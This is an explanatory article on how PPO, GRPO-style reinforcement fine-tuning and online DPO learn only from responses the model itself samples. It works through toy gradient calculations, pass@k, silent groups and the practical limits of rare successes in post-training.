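# How PPO, reinforcement fine-tuning and online DPO depend on the responses the base model samples

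## Training a language model on its own responses

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet much use as an assistant or problem solver, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training now uses text that the model itself produces. The developer gives the model a prompt, samples one or more responses, scores or compares them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), reinforcement fine-tuning and online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) all work this way. They use different rules to turn scores into parameter changes, but in all three only responses that the model has produced receive scores. How much this matters depends on how probable the missing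 response was.

### The probability of a response

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives in this form (with the prompt written out separately here):

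$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token has probability 0.9, a particular 100-token response appears about once in 38,000 samples. Almost any particular long response is therefore rare, including the excellent ones. This isn't a problem when many different wordings would be good enough, because training can work with any of them. The total probability of all the responses that would score well therefore matters more than the probability of any one of them.

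That total depends on a setting called temperature. Before applying the softmax, the sampler divides every logit by a number τ. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy example in which the prompt is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
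|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The paper itself gives "cat" a probability of about 0.90 at the lowest temperature, which looks like an error.) "Car" is ten times as likely at the highest temperature as at the lowest, even though the model's parameters are the same. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this random sampling of tokens as the most basic form of exploration in language-model training, and adds that temperature does not systematically encourage deep or structural exploration. This is because a higher temperature flattens every token choice by the same rule, so it makes arithmetic errors more likely as well as new approaches to the problem.

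### Imitation, feedback and the KL penalty

Supervised fine-tuning is the older and simpler way to change what a model produces. Someone other than the model supplies the response, for example a human writer or a stronger model. Training then raises the probability of that text token by token, by minimising the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. The model doesn't need to have produced anything like it before. If the model gives the next word of the demonstration a probability of 0.001, the update still raises that probability, and pushes harder on the word's logit than it would for a word the model already favoured. However, someone has to be able to write or find a good response first.

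Training on the model's own candidates removes that requirement but adds another. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert contrasts supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by where the samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning draws them from data, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model itself. Practitioners call training data on-policy when the current policy generated it and off-policy when something else did. The RLHF Book notes that some use "on-policy" more loosely, for text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict sense is more useful for working out which responses a model can learn from, because every update changes what it will sample next.

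DPO learns from comparisons, but it is not necessarily on-policy. In the original version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the developer collects pairs of responses and human judgments on them beforehand, then trains on that fixed set. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that those responses often come from a different model, and that the policy moves further away from them as training goes on. Their remedy, online DPO, samples a new pair from the current policy at each step.

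The base model is the model that tuning starts from, whichever method is used. It may have had only pretraining, but often it has also gone through supervised fine-tuning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model of the same name, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for tasks in which the model uses software tools, and for general conversation. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has learned much of what it can sample from people's demonstrations.

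The feedback comes from one or more of three kinds of source. One is a reward model, a neural network that gives a response a numerical score. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of responses drawn from the fine-tuned model, and the developer trains the network so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer. Under the usual formula, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The network can score any text, but its scores are extrapolations from the comparisons people made.

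An automatic grader checks a response against a fixed standard, such as a set of tests for a program or the known answer to a maths problem, and usually returns 1 or 0. Reinforcement fine-tuning typically uses such graders, and much of the research literature calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses. Guo and colleagues use a larger language model as the judge. They run each comparison in both orders and average the results, because such judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt.

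*GLM-5* combines several of these. Its general round uses fixed rules, reward models that output a score directly, and generative reward models, which are language models prompted to evaluate a response. The report describes the generative models as harder for the policy to exploit but noisier than the direct scorers. All of these only score responses, so a grader that would accept a correct proof can't reward one until the policy samples it.

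Scores alone can pull a policy a long way from where it started, so many recipes subtract a penalty for drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the base model, as the reference model, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The divergence is multiplied by β to give the penalty. If the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 draws and the policy learns to give it every time,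 the divergence is about 9.2. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.92, which cancels nearly all of a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The first reason is weaker when the score comes from a test suite, and Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *GLM-5* drops it to speed up improvement. Even without the penalty, training still depends on the base model, because the policy starts out as the base model and generates the candidate responses.

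### Counting successes with pass@k

One response shows little about what a model can produce, so researchers usually sample several and report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this measure a standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems graded by unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The probability that a single sample passes varies widely between problems, and is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for the three that the paper prints as examples.

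Drawing exactly k samples per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. Take 10 samples of which 2 are correct, and let k be 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, and 56 of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and the bias runs downwards. The proper formula has conditions of its own. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, it assumes that the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt and that n is reasonably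 large relative to k.

Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for one mid-sized version of Codex was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single attempt does best by staying close to the model's most likely answer, but more varied answers raise the chance that at least one of a hundred is correct. A pass@k score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

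Researchers still routinely use this measure. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model averaged 10% on single attempts and solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Pass@k overstates a model's usefulness to a user without a grader, who doesn't know which of 16 answers to keep, but training has a grader to identify the correct ones. *GLM-5* samples 32 responses per prompt in its reasoning round, so pass@32 under the training settings is roughly the share of prompts for which that round has any correct response to reinforce. Some prompts may have none, because *GLM-5* deliberately uses maths and science problems that its developers' previous model solved rarely or never and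 that stronger models could solve.

A model can also succeed by luck. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, treats pass@k as only a proxy for real ability, since enough samples will include correct answers by chance when the set of possible answers is small. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one within 512 tries about 40% of the time.

### Absent, or only rare

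Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a base model gives some positive probability to every finite response that the generation rules permit, because a softmax over finite logits never returns zero. All of these responses are therefore in the support of the model's distribution, which is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. If that is enough for a response to count as "in" the base model, the model already contains a correct proof of every theorem that has one within the length limit, along with all the wrong proofs, and no training method could add anything.

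The sampler can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Many set-ups use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and discards the rest. In the toy example at temperature 0.5, "cat" and "ball" have a total probability of 0.98, so the sampler would discard "car". At temperature 1 their total is only 0.90, so it would keep "car".

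Training depends on effective support, meaning the responses likely enough to appear within a stated number of draws. Wu and colleagues define this precisely for each question by adding up the probabilities of all correct responses under the sampling settings in use. They call the question accessible if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so they draw n responses and check whether any passes. If a question's success probability is far below 1/n, the sample will seldom contain a success. Qu concludes that no finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so failing to find a solution means only that none appeared within a particular sampling budget.

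Whether a problem counts as within a model's reach can depend on how many responses are sampled. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues draw up to 8,192 responses per question in their maths comparisons, so they would expect about eight successes and count the problem as within reach. A training step that draws 32 responses has about a 3% chance of including a success. A step without one doesn't rule out success later, because training may return to the problem after the policy has changed. But "absent from the base model" can only sensibly mean too rare to appear in a given number of responses under given sampling settings.

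If the base model almost never samples a good solution, can training on its own responses still find one? And if it produces a harmful response only once in 100,000 samples, can the same training correct it, given that feedback will rarely have a chance to discourage it?

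## Where sampled responses enter PPO, reinforcement fine-tuning and online DPO

Both questions depend on what a training step does to a response that the policy didn't sample. As a simple example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the policy samples A, A, B and C.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
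| C | 0.0499 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0 |

D is the best response, but the policy produces it only once in 10,000 draws. The toy example treats each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the same simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider it reasonable because only the text written so far changes as a model writes.

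### A PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. The usual way of applying it to language models comes from Ouyang and colleagues (2022). According to Song and colleagues, PPO takes its scores from a reward model that the developer has already trained on human comparisons.

Each PPO step starts by freezing a copy of the policy, π_old, and sampling responses from it. The reward model scores them. A further network, called the value function or critic, estimates at each token the score that the policy will reach on average from there. The advantage is the amount by which the outcome beat that estimate. The optimiser then makes several passes over the same responses, maximising

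$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In a language model, a_t is a token and s_t is the prompt plus the text before that token. Â_t is the advantage, and ρ_t is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since sampling. The average is taken over the tokens of responses that the frozen copy produced, so it has no term for any other response.

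The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, or that of a token with a negative advantage has fallen by 20%. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still contributes a gradient. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, it averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than random on one task.

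Because the limit is a percentage, it leaves less room for rare choices. If each toy response were a single token, C could rise from 0.0499 to about 0.06 before the incentive disappeared. Had the policy drawn D, the same limit would be 0.00012. (The clip only removes the incentive to go further, so a large gradient step can still overshoot it.)

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same objective and adds that, in practice, PPO computes advantages from the critic's estimates using generalised advantage estimation. This method sums the changes in the critic's estimate from token to token, plus any reward, and usually gives less weight to later tokens. If the score arrives only at the end and later tokens count in full, the sum is the final score minus the critic's estimate at the current token.

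In the toy example, suppose the critic has learned the policy's true average reward on this prompt, which is 0.27. The advantages of the four draws are −0.07, −0.07, 0.13 and 0.33. They add up to 0.32 rather than zero because this batch was luckier than average, with C appearing once in four draws even though its probability is about one in twenty.

### A GRPO step

Reinforcement fine-tuning follows the same sequence, usually with an automatic grader instead of a reward model. One common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison:

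$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response i gets this advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. The toy group has a mean reward of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.166, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. A group's advantages always add up to zero, because the differences from the mean cancel out and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change that.

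If all the responses in a group get the same score, because every answer is right or every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make a similar point about REINFORCE, the older algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. When rewards are only 0 or 1, its estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

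A critic changes this slightly. If the policy had drawn A four times, GRPO would do nothing, but PPO would compare each A's reward with the critic's estimate of 0.27 and give it an advantage of −0.07. A would become less likely. The lost probability would go mostly to B, the next most common response, because the batch contains no information about which alternative is good.

Developers do not agree on one algorithm. In 2024 Song and colleagues described PPO as by far the most popular choice for training against a reward model. Huang and colleagues report that the recipes for leading open models now show little consensus on basic matters, including which objective to optimise. The Kimi models, for example, are trained with a squared-error loss that fits the logarithm of the policy's probability ratio to the reward minus a baseline, instead of the usual form of PPO or GRPO. These methods still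 sample responses and score them before each update.

### An online DPO step

Online DPO replaces scores with a choice between two responses. The policy answers the prompt twice, a judge picks the better answer, and the optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the winning response, y_l is the losing one, and h(y) is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the loser's. The loss uses no separate reward model, and β sets how strongly it ties the policy to the reference model. Online DPO uses the same formula as ordinary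 DPO and changes only where the pairs come from. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, shows this by writing the average over pairs sampled from the current policy. The same loop also works with losses other than the logistic one, including a squared loss, according to the survey.

The four toy draws make two pairs if taken in order. The first pair is A and A, which contributes nothing because the two halves of the formula cancel. The second is B and C, from which a competent judge picks C, so the update makes C more likely and B less likely.

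*SAIL* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes variants of online DPO in which the model supplies its own preferences, with no outside judge. The DPO-trained model has an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between its own probability for an output and the reference model's, and this reward can rank a new pair of outputs. This makes labels easy to produce, but the model still ranks only outputs it has generated.

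### The gradient on an unsampled response

Suppose each of the four toy responses has its own logit, which training can change without affecting the others. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial \theta_z} = \mathbf{1}[y = z] - \pi(z)$$

where θ_z is the logit of response z, and the indicator **1**[y = z] is 1 when y and z are the same response and 0 otherwise. In words, making a sampled response more likely pushes its own logit up. It also pushes every logit down in proportion to that response's current probability.

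All three algorithms move the parameters along a weighted sum of such terms, with one weight c_i for each candidate y_i. In PPO and GRPO the weight is the advantage. In a DPO pair the winner gets a positive weight and the loser gets the same weight with a minus sign. Adding up the terms gives the gradient on any logit:

$$g_z = \sum_{i:\, y_i = z} c_i \;-\; \pi(z) \sum_i c_i$$

Since no candidate was D, the first sum is empty for D, which leaves

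$$g_D = -\pi(D) \sum_i c_i$$

D's reward appears nowhere in this expression. The gradient would be the same if D were the worst response in the toy.

The weights add up to zero in GRPO and in a DPO pair, so the gradient on D's logit is exactly zero. With PPO's critic, the advantages average 0.08, so the gradient on D's logit is −0.08 times D's probability, or −0.000008. The table shows the change in each logit after one step of size 1, averaged over the four candidates for PPO and GRPO and over the two pairs for online DPO. The policy starts equal to the reference model, and β is 0.1.

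| Algorithm | A | B | C | D | D's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic at 0.27 | −0.091 | +0.013 | +0.079 | −0.000008 | 0.000106 |
| GRPO | −0.452 | +0.075 | +0.377 | 0 | 0.000127 |
| Online DPO | 0 | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0 | 0.0001005 |

The sizes aren't comparable between rows, because each algorithm scales its weights differently and a developer would choose a different learning rate for each. (A single step of GRPO this large would also run well past the clip.)

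D's probability still rises in every row, by 27% under GRPO, even though its logit barely moves. Probabilities must add up to one, so when A's falls, the other responses gain what A loses. This renormalisation doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so a fifth response with D's probability and a reward of zero would have risen by exactly as much. In the online DPO row, even A, the worst of the four, rises from 0.700 to 0.703, because it never appeared in a pair with a different response.

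Renormalisation won't make D common either. In the GRPO step, C went from 499 to 727 times as likely as D. That ratio keeps growing as long as the policy samples C and not D. D may gain some probability at first, but it starts losing probability once C has taken most of what A and B had.

The exact zero holds only under some conditions. PPO and GRPO often make several passes over one batch. After the first update, the probability ratios are no longer 1 and the clip switches off some terms, so the weights may stop cancelling. The weights in a DPO pair cancel on every pass. Some recipes also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly; Schulman and colleagues include one as an option. If the optimiser computes the bonus over all possible outputs, it raises D's logit directly. A KL penalty computed the same way also does this once D's probability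 has fallen below its value under the reference model. However, neither depends on D's reward, and in the toy example the bonus raises D's logit by less than 0.001 even at full weight.

### Shared parameters

Real language models apply a softmax at every token instead of having one logit per response, so responses that start the same way share the probabilities of their opening tokens. If D begins with the same words as C, training that rewards C also makes D's opening more likely. At the first token where they differ, this training raises the probability of C's token and lowers the probability of D's.

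This also limits where the advantages in GRPO cancel. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so their weights at the first token position add up to zero. At later positions, only one response in the group may contain a given prefix, and the total weight there is that response's advantage. If the advantage is negative, the update makes the tokens the policy didn't choose at that point more likely, and the ones that were already most probable gain the most. The update moves the policy away from a response that scored poorly, without any information about which alternative is better.

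Responses with no words in common share something too, because the same network weights produce all of them. For a small step of size η, the change in D's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(D) \approx \eta \sum_i c_i \, \nabla \log \pi(D) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

The dot product is large and positive when parameter changes that make y_i more likely also make D more likely. If D is a long proof and C is a partial one that uses the same method, rewarding C may well make D more likely. It could also make D less likely, for instance if C scored well by using a shortcut that D avoids. The algorithm doesn't check which has happened until the policy samples D.

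Song and colleagues find that shared parameters matter for DPO in particular. Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. A single step on one pair can't do this in the toy example, where the preferred response always gains probability, but it can in a network. The lost probability then has to go to responses outside the training data. Song and colleagues show that this shift is desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the network generalises from them to the best response. Without that generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses, much as the toy step raised A.

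The zero-gradient result shows that training can make D more likely only through what D shares with responses the policy did sample. How much they share is an empirical question, so the result doesn't prove that training can never find D.

### Choosing between poor candidates

Now suppose online DPO samples A and B. The judge picks B, whose reward is 0.4, although the best available response has a reward of 1.0. With β at 0.1, the update raises B's logit by 0.05 and lowers A's by 0.05. The update would be the same if B's reward were 0.99, because the label records only which response won. A human expert who thought both responses were bad and the model should have tried something else could not record that in the label.

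GRPO has much the same limitation. Dividing all the toy rewards by ten would leave the group's advantages unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. The best answer in a poor group is reinforced as strongly as the best answer in an excellent one. PPO's critic estimates the usual reward from earlier batches, so PPO can discourage a response that scores below that estimate even when nothing better was sampled alongside it. But the critic also learns only from sampled responses.

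*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes online DPO's reliance on either-or preferences as a bottleneck and proposes that the AI judge give numerical rewards instead. These rewards include the size of the gap between A and B, which preferences omit, but D's score is unknown with either method.

Training can still reach good responses by favouring the less poor candidate at each step. The GRPO step in the table raised C from 5% to 9%, so later batches will contain C more often and A less. If the best responses are small variations on fairly good ones, a policy can reach them through a series of comparisons that never include an excellent one. This is a major reason for sampling new responses at each step. Gradual improvement works less well when the best response requires a quite different approach and intermediate attempts at that approach score badly, because each step then favours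 the familiar approach.

### Responses from elsewhere

Training is online when it collects new responses from the policy as it goes, and offline when it uses a set fixed in advance. Online training is not always strictly on-policy. By PPO's second pass over a batch, the policy has already changed, so the responses come from a slightly older version of it.

Supervised fine-tuning can train on D as a demonstration once someone writes it down. One step of size 1 on D would raise its logit by 0.9999 and its probability from 0.0001 to 0.00046.

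Offline DPO can use D too. If the fixed dataset contains a pair in which people preferred D to A, the first step raises D's logit by 0.05, the same amount C's would rise if C were in D's place. Whether such a pair exists depends on where the responses came from. Song and colleagues note that some studies assume the pairs come from the reference model, while others allow a different source. If they come from the reference model, D will almost never be in the data. Offline DPO then misses D just as online DPO does, and because its dataset is fixed, it has no chance to add D later.

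The standard PPO recipe also has an offline part, because its reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Those comparisons might include D, or a very similar response, written by a person or a stronger model. The reward model would then give D a high score, but only after the policy had sampled it.

Offline data have the opposite weakness. *BPO* (2024) points out that a model trained on a fixed set of preferences gets no feedback on its own outputs. If it has a bad habit that doesn't appear in the dataset, no label will discourage that habit, however common it is. Guo and colleagues designed online DPO to fix this. Developers therefore choose between candidates that match the policy's actual behaviour and candidates that can go beyond it, and they often use both at different stages of training. Song and colleagues prove that online methods need weaker conditions on the preference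 data than DPO does, a result that depends on how coverage works.

Online versions of DPO usually keep the same reference model throughout training, even though the policy that generates the responses changes. *BPO* instead keeps the policy close to the model that collected the latest samples. This changes how far the policy can move in each round, but the candidate responses still come from the model being trained.

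### OpenAI's advice on a 0% success rate

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, describes a service in which the customer supplied prompts and a grader and OpenAI ran the training. For each prompt, the service sampled several answers, graded them, and applied a policy-gradient update. In an example log from a real job, one step involved about 500 responses that averaged 3,300 reasoning tokens.

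OpenAI is closing the service. It has refused new fine-tuning customers since May 2026, and existing ones can create jobs only until 6 January 2027. The guide lists only one supported model, o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the model shut down on schedule. The graders for evaluations shut down on 30 November, and those for fine-tuning follow the January timetable. Microsoft sold a similar service for the same model and was still extending it to new regions in April (Microsoft, 2026).

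OpenAI's guide tells customers that the model must already have some success at the task, and that a model with a 0% success rate "cannot bootstrap to higher performance levels" by reinforcement fine-tuning. It also advises against the method when a model scores at the absolute minimum or maximum. This is consistent with GRPO's algebra, in which equal scores provide no learning signal. Microsoft similarly warns that rewards that are too sparse or too uniform produce weak learning signals.

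A grader that gives partial credit can help with this. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends scores that rise smoothly as answers improve, rather than pass-or-fail scores. If the toy grader gave 1 to D and 0 to everything else, all four draws would score zero and GRPO would make no change. The graded rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at least let training move from A towards C. That helps only if moving towards C also makes D more likely, and the customer has to design the partial credit so that it does.

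OpenAI's rule concerns success on a task as a whole, so it doesn't rule out training on individual prompts that the model always fails. Successes on easier prompts change the shared weights, and the model may then begin to solve harder ones. *GLM-5* relies on something like this when it includes training problems that the previous model rarely or never solved. The rule is hard to apply exactly, because a customer can only estimate the success rate from a sample. Microsoft suggests a baseline test on 10 to 100 examples, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 100.

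## The chance of sampling a rare response, and what happens when it is missed

If a policy gives a certain kind of response with probability p, a single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. Draws for the same prompt are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance for three values of p. The last column gives the chance that an online DPO pair contains one success and one failure, which is 2p(1 − p).

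| p | 2 draws miss | 16 draws miss | 128 draws miss | Pair has one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 19% | 0.0001% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 85% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 0.2% |

When p is 0.01, a group of 16 responses contains no success 85% of the time, and only 2% of pairs contain one success and one failure. Mixed pairs are so rare because each pair has only two responses. If a developer splits 16 responses into eight pairs, at least one pair is mixed about 15% of the time, which is as often as a group of 16 includes a success.

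If each draw succeeds with probability p, it takes roughly 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of at least one success, or 299 draws at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes.

Training can return to the same prompt, however. Over ten visits with 16 draws each, if p stays at 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 80%. Training also uses many prompts at once. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If every prompt had a 1% success rate, about 76 of the 512 would produce at least one success. At one in 100,000, the chance of any success in the whole batch would be only 8%. Training is therefore slow and wasteful at a 1% success rate, and at a much lower rate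 there may be no successes to learn from.

### Small errors in long solutions

Success can be this rare even when the model is fairly good at every part of a task. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it completes the solution with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. A group of 16 responses would contain no correct solution 83% of the time.

Modest improvements in per-step accuracy are valuable because they compound. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 12% of the time, and a group of 16 responses contains no correct solution only 13% of the time. Training on easier problems that use the same steps can therefore make a correct solution to a hard problem likely enough to sample, even if the policy has never solved that problem.

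This calculation is only approximate because it assumes that errors are independent and final. A language model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Its errors may also cluster in the responses where it misunderstands the problem, leaving other responses with none. Both effects would make complete solutions more common than the product of the step probabilities. But a grader that checks only the final answer still gives a response with 19 correct steps the same zero as a response with none.

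### When every candidate fails

If every response in a GRPO group scores zero, every advantage is zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty, if there is one, then contributes a gradient for that group.

This happens often in practice. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, calculates that with a 6% success rate and groups of eight, over 60% of groups give no gradient. Its remedy includes partial credit for code that compiles, which separates some failures from others. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a group almost never solves the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

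The effect of missing a rare response depends on whether the policy succeeds on other problems in the training set. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a logic puzzle called Arrow Maze that it never solved in 16 attempts at the start. The model made no progress in 16 hours of training. On another puzzle, where its pass@16 started above zero but below 20%, GRPO training proceeded normally.

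*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks individual prompts, selecting those for which every response was wrong at an early checkpoint and following them through the rest of training. With GRPO, the model slowly learned to solve some of them because what it learned on other prompts carried over. The paper promotes a rival method that learned faster, but its finding about GRPO is consistent with how shared parameters work, since an update on one prompt can change the responses to others.

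*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measures the share of problems on which every response is wrong, at each step of two GRPO variants, and finds that a higher share goes with lower performance. This is weak evidence that the missing signal causes the poor performance, since a weaker model will have more of these problems anyway.

When every response in a batch fails, PPO can still make those responses less likely if its critic predicted a higher reward. But the critic also trains on those failures, so its prediction falls. If the true success rate is 1%, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a well-trained critic predicts 0.01. Each failure then has an advantage of only −0.01 and changes the policy very little, but a success would have an advantage of 0.99 and still change it strongly if one were sampled.

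If both responses in an online DPO pair are failures, the pair has no valid winner. If an automatic checker labels the pair, the developer can drop it, and the two responses are wasted, much like a GRPO group in which every response is wrong. A judge that has to choose will still pick a winner. Its label is useful if one failure is closer to being right. Otherwise the label depends on something irrelevant, such as length, tone or the order of the two responses.

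When p is 0.01, there are about 50 pairs of failures for every mixed pair, so even a slight bias in how the judge ranks failures matters. A judge that picked the longer of two failures 51% of the time would favour length in a net 2% of all pairs, which is about the same share as the pairs that favour a correct answer over a wrong one. Over a long run, this bias would add up because it is consistent, whereas random choices between failures would mostly cancel out.

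### When every candidate succeeds

A group of correct answers is just as uninformative to GRPO, since its advantages are all zero too. Bay and Yearick call both kinds silent groups. For a pass-or-fail grader and a group of size G, the chance of getting one is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

They applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Drawing groups directly from the recorded results gave a figure within two percentage points of that estimate.

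All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* first ran GRPO on only 30 prompts, and the model did not learn. A harmful request could produce eight refusals and a harmless one eight helpful answers, all with a reward of 1. Training revisited each prompt about 80 times, so a prompt that had reached this state kept taking up space in the batches without providing a learning signal. With 1,000 prompts, the model did learn. The paper attributes the difference to saturation but does not report how many groups had identical rewards.

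An all-correct group is usually less of a problem than an all-wrong one, since the policy already does well on that prompt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-wrong group as more serious because the policy hasn't yet produced anything to learn from. But an all-correct group can also miss a rare failure. If the policy fails 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no failure, and the same applies when the failure is a harmful response.

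### Discarding silent groups

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps groups that provide no gradient out of the batch. The system samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and draws more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups.

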